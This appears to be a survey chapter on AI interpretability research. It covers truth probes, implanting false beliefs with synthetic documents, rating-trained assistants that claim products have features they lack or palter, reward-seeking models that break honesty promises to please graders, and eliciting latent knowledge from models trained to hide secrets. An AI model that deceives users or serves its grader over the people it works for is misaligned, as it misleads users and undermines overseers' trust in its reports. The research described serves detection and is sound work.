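A signal that behaves like this could represent what the world is like, what the speaker believes, or which answer the context calls for. The three normally agree, because the default assistant mostly believes true things and its training rewards it for saying them. They differ when a model plays a flat-earther and the answer is "The Earth is round." A signal about the world should mark that answer as true, while the other two should mark it as false.

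The reversal on opposite day is best explained by the probe reading the expected answer, since nobody in that conversation believes the falsehoods. The drift in longer conversations could come from the probe reading what the speaker believes. In a scripted argument between two AI systems about whether they are conscious, the signal flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science-fiction stories changed it much less, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role and that its underlying beliefs haven't changed. They can't tell whether the probe reads the speaker's beliefs or the expected answer, though, because we expect characters in a conversation to say what they believe.

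The Nora test does separate them. On Llama, eight of the nine earlier probes tended to rank the true answer above the one Nora believes, and eight tended to rank the true answer below a false one when answering truthfully broke an instruction. Those probes therefore seem to follow the expected answer more than the speaker's beliefs. This doesn't hold for models in general, since the chat version of the statement probe scored 0.00 on the Nora test with Gemma 3 and 1.00 with Gemma 4.

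Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a signal that followed the actual facts much more closely. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and used a probe to score false claims the figure would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and true ones score 1, training Llama 3.3 70B to speak as the character raised the score of these claims by only 0.05, to 0.43. The claims must have scored about 0.38 before training, which suggests that the probe partly responds to how plausible a claim sounds.

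When a user challenged the models trained in this way, they defended the false claims only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the character also accepted. A more intensive form of character training raised the probe scores of the false claims by 0.12 and made the model defend them 62% of the time, so training a model to play a role can change its internal representations as well as what it says. Sturgeon's team found small shifts and Lampinen's team found reversals, but they used different models, probes and contexts, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

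All three signals help a model predict text, so a model may well contain a direction for each. A probe's training data determines which direction, or which mixture, it finds. To isolate the truth, the data would have to include statements where the truth conflicts with the speaker, with the expected answer and with common opinion. Researchers can easily produce the first two conflicts with a prompt. The third is much harder, because when nearly everyone is wrong about something, the people who write the labels usually are too.

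## What happens to representations when falsehood pays?

Most of the tasks discussed so far reward a system for getting something right about its world. But an animal may do well to treat every rustle in the grass as a predator, and an AI shopping assistant may earn better ratings by saying that a phone has a feature it lacks. Rewards like these could make the system's representation false, or they could leave it accurate and change only what the system does or says. The system could also stop representing the matter if the truth no longer affects how it should act.

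These outcomes can look the same from outside, because in each the assistant tells the customer that the phone supports 5G. They differ in how the assistant would behave on other tasks and in whether anyone could recover the truth from its internal states.

### Beliefs that are useful because they are false

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett asked whether natural selection has given people false beliefs that are useful in themselves. Most false beliefs have other origins. Some, such as delusions, arise when the mind's process for forming beliefs breaks down. Others come from a mind that is working normally but has limits. McKay and Dennett compare these to a computer program that uses Newton's physics, which gives the right answer for an apple falling from a tree but the wrong one for an apple near the speed of light, even though nothing in the program is broken.

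A distortion can also be a by-product of something useful. Some car mirrors give drivers a wider view but make other cars look farther away than they are. Drivers would be better off with the wider view and no distortion. McKay and Dennett could think of nothing closer to a useful falsehood than an imaginary alarm clock that secretly sets itself ten minutes ahead at night, to give its owner extra time in the morning. Here the false reading itself helps, but only until the owner finds out and subtracts the ten minutes.

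### Fleeing from a predator that probably isn't there

Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, might seem to supply many real examples. It starts from the fact that one mistake can do much more harm than the opposite mistake. Suppose an animal hears a rustle that has a 0.05 probability of coming from a predator. Staying when there is a predator reduces the animal's fitness by 100 units, and fleeing when there is none reduces it by 1. The expected loss from staying is $0.05 \times 100 = 5$, and the expected loss from fleeing is $0.95 \times 1 = 0.95$. The animal should therefore flee, even though there will be no predator 19 times out of 20.

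An animal whose credence in a predator is exactly 0.05 would flee if it compared the expected losses, because fleeing is the better choice whenever the probability is above $1/101$, or about 1%. So fleeing doesn't show that the animal is too ready to believe in predators. McKay and Dennett exclude cases like this from their list because acting cautiously doesn't commit the animal to a false belief.

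A biased belief could still spread if the animal can't adjust its rule for acting. Suppose it flees only when it thinks a predator is more likely than not. With an accurate credence of 0.05, it would stay and could be killed. If a mutation multiplied its odds by 100, the true odds of 1 to 19 would become 100 to 19, a credence of 0.84, and the animal would flee. It would then behave exactly like an animal with accurate credences and a threshold of about 1%, so selection could not favor either one. Which of them evolves would depend on which mutation came first.

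That tie lasts only while the stakes stay the same. A starving animal might lose 10 units from a false alarm instead of 1, because it abandons a meal it badly needs. Fleeing at a probability of 0.05 then has an expected loss of 9.5 units, against 5 for staying. An animal with accurate credences can raise its threshold for fleeing and keep eating. The biased animal still flees, and loses 4.5 more units on average than if it had stayed, unless its bias also changes with hunger. An interface encoding has the same problem when an animal takes on a second task.

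If the stakes never change and the probability of a predator is always above 1%, the animal doesn't need a credence. A reflex that makes it run from every rustle works just as well and probably uses less energy. Such an animal has no false belief about predators, because it has no state that represents their probability.

A false belief has a clearer advantage if it has an effect that no change in the rule for acting could produce. McKay and Dennett conclude that, of the candidates they examined, only positive illusions qualify. These are overly favorable beliefs about our abilities, prospects and control over events. Suppose a patient with a 30% chance of recovery believes it is 60%, and this confidence reduces stress enough to raise the real chance to 35%. Acting confident without the belief might not have the same effect on the body.

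Even this conclusion is controversial. Ruth Millikan (2010), whose account of biological function McKay and Dennett rely on, questions whether positive illusions meet their criteria. In their reply to commentators, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett report that some saw no convincing evidence for any adaptive misbelief, while others thought it obvious and widespread. The disputed cases are also a narrow class. Confidence might help a patient recover, but a false belief about where the river is has no similar benefit.

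### Training on false documents

Training rewards a language model for falsehood most directly when the training text is false. If thousands of documents give 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, a model that keeps predicting the correct 350°F will have a higher loss on them than one that predicts 450°F. The model could lower its loss by coming to represent 450°F as correct. It could also keep representing 350°F as correct and learn only that documents of this sort give 450°F.

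Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far training changes the belief. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims, and wrote a detailed description of a world in which each claim was true. They compared three ways of implanting the claims:

- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 prompts that were as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
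- **Direct editing.** An algorithm changed the weights that link a subject to a fact, such as cakes to 350°F.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** The researchers trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

They then measured what they call belief depth. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether an implanted claim affected its work on related tasks. They also tested whether the claim would survive pressure, either by telling the model that its training had included something false and asking for its real opinion, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used truth probes to compare the model's activations for implanted claims with those for real facts.

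Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the false claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged, while models trained on documents mostly kept the claims. A reasoning model trained on the cake documents mentioned that 350°F was common advice before settling on 450°F. Giving it more time to think made almost no difference.

How well the documents worked depended on how plausible the claim was. The last column of the table comes from a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in it and searched for a single direction that would separate the false ones from true statements on every topic.

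| Kind of false claim | Example | Did it survive challenges? | Could a probe tell it from real facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | Yes |
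| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The model trained on the gravity documents used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. It had apparently learned to use the false law without losing the true one. That makes sense if a false claim takes hold only when little else the model has learned conflicts with it. Many other texts and calculations involve gravity, but hardly any depend on a golfer's decision.

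On an ordinary truth probe, prompting alone made most of the false claims look true and the facts they replaced look false, although prompted models gave up the claims under pressure. As with models playing characters, the probe was probably responding partly to what the context called for. The stricter probe may err in the other direction by recognizing some implanted claims from their style, since the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. Slocum and colleagues also warn that a difference in representation needn't mean disbelief. The best evidence that some representations became false is therefore the agreement among the tests: the plausible claims affected related tasks, held up against arguments and, in the smaller model, were hard to distinguish from knowledge.

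*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested whether training models to accept prompt-supplied facts in general could produce the same depth of belief as training on each claim. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but in long arguments the models still abandoned a claim more easily than models trained on documents about it.

### Training on human ratings

Ratings reward falsehood differently, because they change which answers are worth giving without providing evidence about the world. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant based on Llama 3 8B before and after training that rewarded it for users' immediate satisfaction. The title refers to philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for truth.

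In each test, a customer wanted a particular feature. The researchers gave the assistant information showing that the cheapest product had the feature, showing that it didn't, or leaving the question open. The customer could see only the price. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the assistant claimed that the feature was present or absent. In the remaining cases it expressed uncertainty.

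| What the assistant knew | Claimed present, before | Claimed present, after | Claimed absent, before | Claimed absent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Nothing either way | 20.9 | 84.5 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 61.9 | 25.8 |

To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. These probabilities changed much less than the model's claims did. They conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

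The multiple-choice questions are weak evidence about internal states, since the answers are also outputs. But the assistant's claims support the same conclusion. After training, it still said the feature was absent 26% of the time when it was absent, and only 1% of the time when it was present. It could not have done this if it had lost the information.

Liang and colleagues also report a sharp rise in paltering, or misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language they studied. An assistant that selects true statements has to distinguish them from false ones, so this too suggests that the training changed its reports more than its knowledge.

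"Machine Bullshit" measures indifference to truth with a Bullshit Index, $1-|r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between a model's credence in a statement and whether it asserts the statement. The index rose by about 0.29 after training. However, it can rise even when a model's claims depend entirely on its beliefs. Suppose a model's credences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it asserts every statement it thinks more likely than not, $r$ is 0.87 and the index is 0.13. If it asserts every statement to which it gives a credence above 0.1, $r$ falls to 0.52 and the index rises to 0.48. In the second case the model still uses its credences but acts on them at a lower threshold, like an animal that flees from a 5% chance of a predator.

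Whether ratings give a model a reason to represent the truth depends on how many of its claims the raters can check. Suppose an assistant is asked whether a phone has 5G, and a rater gives 1 point for "Yes," 0.4 for "No," and −2 for a "Yes" the rater finds to be false. If the rater checks a quarter of all claims, a false "Yes" scores $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 2 = 0.25$ on average, so the assistant scores higher by saying "No" when the phone lacks 5G. If the rater checks only a tenth, a false "Yes" averages 0.7, and "Yes" is the best answer whether or not the phone has 5G. A system that learned only from this second rater would not need to represent whether a phone has 5G.

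Language models are rarely in that position, because they start this phase of training with representations they already learned from prediction, and ratings don't reward them for deleting any of these. For example, the version of Gemma that learned to lie to its rivals in every game still had the true value in its activations. A model that had to learn about a new subject from careless raters alone might never represent the truth about it.

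### Learning what the grader wants

In the phone example, the best answer depends on how often the rater checks. A model that faces different raters could therefore score higher by representing the rater as well as the phone. Much current training replaces human raters with graders, automated processes that score a model's work, for example by testing its code. A model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards is called a reward-seeker.

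Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They used copies saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to increase capability and included no safety training. A reward-seeker and a model that aims to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness, so they used synthetic documents to give the copies beliefs under which the two would behave differently.

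For example, they trained one copy on documents saying that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use the style that the grader prefers in the first set of documents, the gap is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

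and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. It is important that the documents describe both preferences. In early experiments they described only one, and models inferred the others from it. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain style, decided that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted it.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew during o3's training. In the most striking case, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. Some documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others said the reverse. An early copy broke its promise 40% of the time after the first kind of document and 24% after the second. For a late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%. Compared with the second kind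 of document, the first multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 later.

The change seems mostly specific to the grader, rather than a general improvement at applying whatever the late copy read, because its preferences among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little in the coding tests. However, the effect may not extend to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after similar training, and found no such effect.

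The model can do all of this without being wrong about anything except the beliefs the researchers implanted. Although the late copy represented its promise accurately, it did what the grader rewarded. It often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning, and it broke the promise even when it acknowledged the conflict.

These tests measure behavior, but there is also some evidence about the internal states of other models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on Claude Fable 5, in which linear probes showed that the model's internal states differed between environments where cheating was easier and those where it was harder, and that this difference grew over training. When the researchers edited the activations to suppress the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward, so the model was apparently using that representation.

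### Why variety may favor a model of the grader

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly. Suppose half of a model's answers have some trait, and those answers earn 0.6 points on average while the rest earn 0.4. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the trait's share rises from 50% to 60% in one step, even if something else about those answers earned the points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average value of a trait. In its simulations, traits that correlated with reward spread even though the reward function ignored them. A tendency to overstate could spread in the same way.

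In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favors reward-seeking, and proposes that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare.

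Training in more environments can favor working out what the grader wants over tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either way, but is initially 1,000 times more inclined to use the trick. Training lasts 1,000 steps, and at each step every strategy that would have succeeded becomes 1% stronger. With one environment, both strategies grow equally and the trick keeps its lead. With ten environments that share the steps equally, each trick succeeds in only 100 steps and grows by a factor of $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7. Working out what the grader wants succeeds in all 1,000 steps, so that strategy grows by a factor of about 21,000 and ends up almost eight times stronger than any trick.

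This works only if what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the others, as a commenter on *Physics of RL* points out. The calculation also assumes that the general strategy succeeds as often as the tricks do, which it wouldn't if the model often misjudged its graders. The same reasoning favors any other strategy that works in every environment, including honestly trying to do the task, as long as graders reward it.

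Varied tasks favored accurate perception in the animal simulations because many goals depended on the same facts about the world. When a grader scores every task, the grader's standards are among those facts. More variety can therefore push a model to represent both the world and its grader accurately. If the grader is a person, this includes representing what that person is likely to believe.

A model with information about the grader still needs information about the world to predict a grade. Suppose a grader tests a sorting program only on lists of up to ten items. To predict whether the program will pass, a model has to work out how the program handles short lists, but information about its failures on long lists doesn't help. If other graders test long lists, it helps to represent both whether the program works and whether a given grader's tests would reveal a failure.

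## Is there latent knowledge to elicit?

A model that represents both the world and its grader can answer many questions either by reporting what its representation of the world implies or by giving whatever answer the grader will accept. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it represents, even when nobody can check the answer.

### The diamond and the camera

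"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a high-tech vault with a diamond inside. Its main part is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, such as closing a door, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and a search program chooses the actions whose video would get the best rating. Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow, so the program could choose ones that let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, because the video would still look fine.

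Extra cameras might help, but the program could find actions that fool those too. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor. They argue that it must in some sense know about the picture, or it couldn't predict the camera's output once the camera no longer shows the room.

To ask it questions, they add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal states and answers in ordinary language. People can train the reporter only on events they understand, such as clumsy thefts that anyone could spot. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these right:

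- **A direct translator** converts the predictor's representation of the room into an answer.
- **A human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

When the picture hides a theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. The two answer every training question the same way, so their training scores can't show which one we have. If the people who write the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator will even score higher, because it copies the mistakes.

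### Attempts to favor the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues test each possible solution by looking for any situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. One idea is to have someone secretly tamper with the camera and then write the training answers, which would be correct even if the trick fooled everyone else. But a reporter could score just as well by simulating a more careful viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody knows.

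"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers rewarding simplicity. A human simulator has to contain a complete model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more complex, and it could end up more complicated than the model of human reasoning.

Another proposal relies on the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor presumably calculates what happens to the diamond before the video, so training could reward reporters for using only the early steps. The counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. Rigging the camera already ensures that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor may need many more steps to calculate whether the theft happens. None of the proposals works in every situation.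 Christiano gave roughly even odds that a complete solution is possible.

According to *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. We might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. If the predictor instead records what is at every point in space, a direct translator has to search those points for the diamond and decide which of our descriptions fits. The translator's rule is still fairly simple in that case. Christiano and colleagues worry more about mismatches in which the predictor's calculations don't correspond to anything a person would recognize as a concept.

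### Does the predictor hold the answer?

Even a perfect direct translator is useless if the predictor doesn't contain the answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) state that research on eliciting latent knowledge assumes a knowledgeable AI whose behavior we can't trust. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still presents the existence of truth-tracking internal features as a hypothesis.

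We can examine the assumption by asking whether any prediction or plan in training depends on which of the two situations holds. Suppose that thieves sometimes cover the camera with a picture of the diamond, and that half of them then fail to open the diamond's case. The predictor can work out from the vault's actions whether the case is locked. But if the picture always stays up until the recording ends, the footage is the same whether the diamond is stolen or safe, so a predictor that doesn't distinguish the two predicts the footage equally well.

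If the picture falls down in one recording in a hundred, a predictor that has merged the two situations cannot reliably predict what will appear behind the picture. Training then pushes the predictor to distinguish the situations, but only weakly, because the error is rare.

The same reasoning applies to plans. If the owners judge the system only by its videos, its best plan doesn't depend on whether the diamond is really in the case, but it does if they sometimes open the case and penalize the system when it is empty. The diamond's real location also matters to a system that is trying to get the diamond for itself, so the knowledge is most likely to exist in the most worrying situation.

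If "diamond present" and "diamond gone but camera fooled" lead to the same predictions and rewards throughout training, nothing forces a model to tell them apart, and there may be nothing to elicit. If some prediction or plan depends on the difference, a model that makes no avoidable errors must represent that difference. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result.

Christiano and colleagues come close to this test. They list informal signs that a model knows a fact, including that the fact has observable effects and that the best output would have been different if the fact had been different. They don't consider these signs necessary for knowledge. A model can represent more than its training requires, since what it has learned about diamonds and thieves in other situations may also apply to what happens behind the picture.

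Their argument that the predictor knows about the tampering does fairly well on this test. Whenever a guard walks past the diamond, a camera with a picture in front of it records different footage from an uncovered one, so a good predictor has to represent whether the picture is there. It doesn't have to represent where the diamond is, but people only need to know that the camera no longer shows the room to reject the plan. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter to reveal whether the ordinary explanation of a video is true, even if the reporter can't explain what happened instead.

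A perfect fake is a harder case, because the camera still works properly. During the swap, the predictor has to keep track of the real diamond, since the pedestal would look empty if the thief stopped halfway. Afterward, the fake looks the same as the real diamond in all footage, so the predictor no longer needs to record which one is there.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal based on two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. This can work only if the predictor represents the two worlds differently, and predicting identical footage doesn't require it to.

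### Held, derivable or absent

A model's internal states could be related to the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" in four ways.

| Relation | Example | What eliciting could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Held in a human concept | One state indicates whether the diamond is in the vault | We could read the answer directly |
| Held in other concepts | The model records what is at each point in space | We could translate the answer, if we found the right rule |
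| Derivable but not computed | The model represents that the case is open and that the thief's bag is heavier, but never combines the two | We could get the answer by adding the missing reasoning |
| Merged and absent | The model's states are the same whether or not the diamond is there | We could get an honest "I don't know" |

If the model represents the answer using a human concept, the remaining difficulty is finding that representation rather than a confounder, such as a representation of what a viewer would believe. If it uses other concepts, the translation into human concepts may be long, but the answer still affects the model's predictions.

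An answer that is only derivable doesn't count as latent knowledge, because the model isn't using it. A reporter that did the missing reasoning would give a true and perhaps very valuable answer, but that answer wouldn't explain why the model chose its plan. A powerful enough probe could succeed in any of the first three rows of the table, so we couldn't tell from its success which one applies. Causal interventions could help distinguish them. If the model holds the answer, some change to its internal states should alter all the predictions that depend on the diamond. If the answer is only derivable, researchers could change the states that represent the facts it follows from, but no state would represent the answer itself.

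When the model has merged the two situations, no probe can do better than guessing, however many labeled examples researchers give it. Making the model more honest wouldn't help. Researchers would have to change the training so that the difference mattered, for example by adding a scale under the pedestal and having the model predict its readings. The exception is a model whose input still contains the evidence. A transformer can look back at the record of the vault's actions, so researchers might get it to derive the answer from that record.

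### Models trained to give wrong answers

Some of the clearest evidence that models can hold answers they don't give comes from models trained to be wrong. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the name Alice appears with a question but make a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. For example, when asked whether Bob thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, a model says yes if the city is in the Eastern Hemisphere, so it wrongly says yes for Nairobi.

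The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, to imitate a situation in which people can check a model only when the questions are easy and the model is truthful. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an AUROC for truth of 0.53 on his hard questions, while a probe trained on correct answers reached 0.87 on Alice's. The best probe trained on easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, which closes about three quarters of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87.

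Labels mattered. Contrast-consistent search, which needs hardly any labels, closed 54% of the gap when the researchers used only Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they used all the questions, as its design allows.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learns what the probes' outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual, without determining the right answer. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector might suit the vault, where people mainly need a warning that the ordinary explanation of a video is false.

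In the questions about hemispheres, Bob's name comes before the city's, and his answer depends only on how far east the city is, so the model could have ignored how far north it is. Yet the best probe closed 92% of the gap on these questions. Activations can therefore contain a correct answer that the output doesn't require. The probe may have been reading latitude from something like the map that researchers found in Llama 2. If so, the model held the answer in a slightly different concept.

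But the training that planted Bob's errors also rewarded the models for answering Alice correctly. That training distinguished true answers from false ones, so under the theory we would expect the models to represent the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would do so if it had never been rewarded for true answers. The researchers also knew all the answers, and on questions with known answers, a simulator of a well-informed person would score as well as a direct translator.

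### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge that nobody had planted. They asked three language models about 1,700 questions such as who someone's spouse is or which label released a record, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They define a model's knowledge of a question by how well some method of scoring answers ranks the correct ones above the incorrect ones:

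$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}.$$

If the candidates include two wordings of the right answer and three wrong answers, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A method that ranks the right answer higher in five of them has $K = 5/6$, or about 0.83.

External methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that the model would write the answer or the probability that it would say "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a linear probe that reads the activations for a question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal method gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external one.

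It did so for all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms (as in an increase from 0.5 to 0.7). The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the model's own answers, accuracy rose by 12% in relative terms. They estimate that it could rise by a further 40% if the model produced the right answers that the probe would rank first.

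Part of the gap may reflect the probe's training on about 2,000 questions of the same kinds with known answers, which the external methods didn't have. The strongest cases also show the model recognizing the right answer rather than recalling it. The researchers had to supply that answer before the probe could pick it out, and the model may have assessed it only after reading it. Needing to supply the answer wouldn't matter much for the diamond, which is either in the vault or not. But it would matter for an unknown cure or an unfamiliar kind of sabotage, because nobody could supply the right answer.

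The models learned these facts in ordinary training and had no evident reason to conceal them, so the experiment tests whether they can retrieve the facts rather than whether they are honest. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database, so people already knew every answer.

### Secret words and activation oracles

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give. The researchers recovered the word both by clever prompting and by examining the model's activations. This also fits the theory, since hints for "gold" would be bad hints for "moon", so training separates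 the two words.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a larger set of secret-keeping models that Cywiński's team had built. The set includes 20 Taboo models, models that assume the user's gender but deny knowing it, and a model that follows coded instructions without revealing them. The best method that used only the models' outputs was to have each model continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is".

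An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert activations from the model they are studying where words would normally go, and add a question such as "Is this statement true?" Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, none of which used activations from a model with a secret. In these examples, the oracles answered questions about a model's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words that came before or after the activations.

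The oracle still named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. For the coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did at least as well as the best method that used only the models' outputs.

Another of their tests shows how knowledge can be available to a model without being in its activations. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle about her favorite food and other details. The oracles for the openly available models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku 35%. Yet when asked directly, the openly available models answered over 80% of such questions correctly. A model may not need to retrieve Maria's favorite food when it reads her name.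 The answer would then be derivable from its weights, and asking the model directly would work better than any reading of its activations.

We also can't assume that an oracle's answers are correct. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of their free-text answers are too generic to check. When an oracle doesn't report a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations represent from what an oracle can put into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

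Researchers planted all of these secrets and knew what to look for. The models may not have believed some of them firmly. Cooney and colleagues found that earlier models trained to hide the user's gender, including those from Cywiński's team, applied their belief about it to new tasks much less reliably than Cooney's models did.

### Testing for answers that nobody can check

All of these experiments use questions with known answers, because otherwise researchers couldn't score the results. Mallen and colleagues mention a partial solution called sandwiching, in which people who know less than the model try to get the truth out of it, and experts who know more than it check whether they succeeded. This can show whether a method works for people who couldn't have found the answer themselves, but not whether it works on questions beyond all human experts, where the model's concepts may also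 be furthest from ours.

Sandwiching doesn't test whether the knowledge exists. A 2023 benchmark by Fabien Roger and others comes closer. According to Mallen and colleagues, the researchers trained models on several indirect measurements of an outcome rather than on the outcome itself, then checked whether probes or further training could recover the outcome when the measurements were misleading. Nobody had taught these models the true outcome, which is an advantage when testing whether there is anything to elicit. Mallen's team sees it as a drawback, because a highly capable model would presumably know the true outcome.

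Researchers could test the theory's prediction more directly by training two predictors, each on a different set of footage from a simulated vault. In the first set, the picture in front of the camera would sometimes fall. In the second, it never would, and nothing else in the footage would depend on what was behind it. If a probe trained on correct labels could find the diamond's location in the first predictor but not in the second, that would be good evidence that separation determines what a model represents. If the probe could find the location in both, models would be representing more than their training requires, and the assumption behind the search for latent knowledge would be safer than the theory suggests.

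### When does held information amount to belief?

Talk of what a model "knows" suggests something like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should be right about most things that the model has had every chance to learn. We interpret a speaker of an unknown language in a similar way, by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy.
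- **Coherence.** It should agree with itself across negations, combinations and rewordings. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "The dog is to the left of the cup."
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding should work on every subject. If the truth direction pointed one way for cities and the opposite way for numbers, we would need a different method for each.
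- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it works out what to write. If researchers edit its representation of "75 is bigger than 50" to look false, it might start recommending a $75 record player as cheaper than a $50 one.

These conditions help distinguish the four ways a model could be related to an answer. An answer that the model holds in a human concept could meet all of them. An answer that it holds in other concepts could meet all except uniformity, because we might need a new translation for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a matter of our methods, so with better translation the answer could meet that condition too. An answer that is only derivable fails the condition of use, however accurately a probe can compute it. An answer that the model has merged with its opposite fails on accuracy.

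We can test accuracy only where we already know the answers. Coherence is easier to test because we can check it without knowing the answer. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, though nobody knows which. But many properties other than truth are also coherent, so eliciting an unknown answer depends heavily on uniformity. We have to trust that a method that works on known facts also works on unknown ones. Herrmann and Levinstein think the evidence on uniformity is weak but somewhat unfavorable, since Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions could differ even between closely related kinds of statement.

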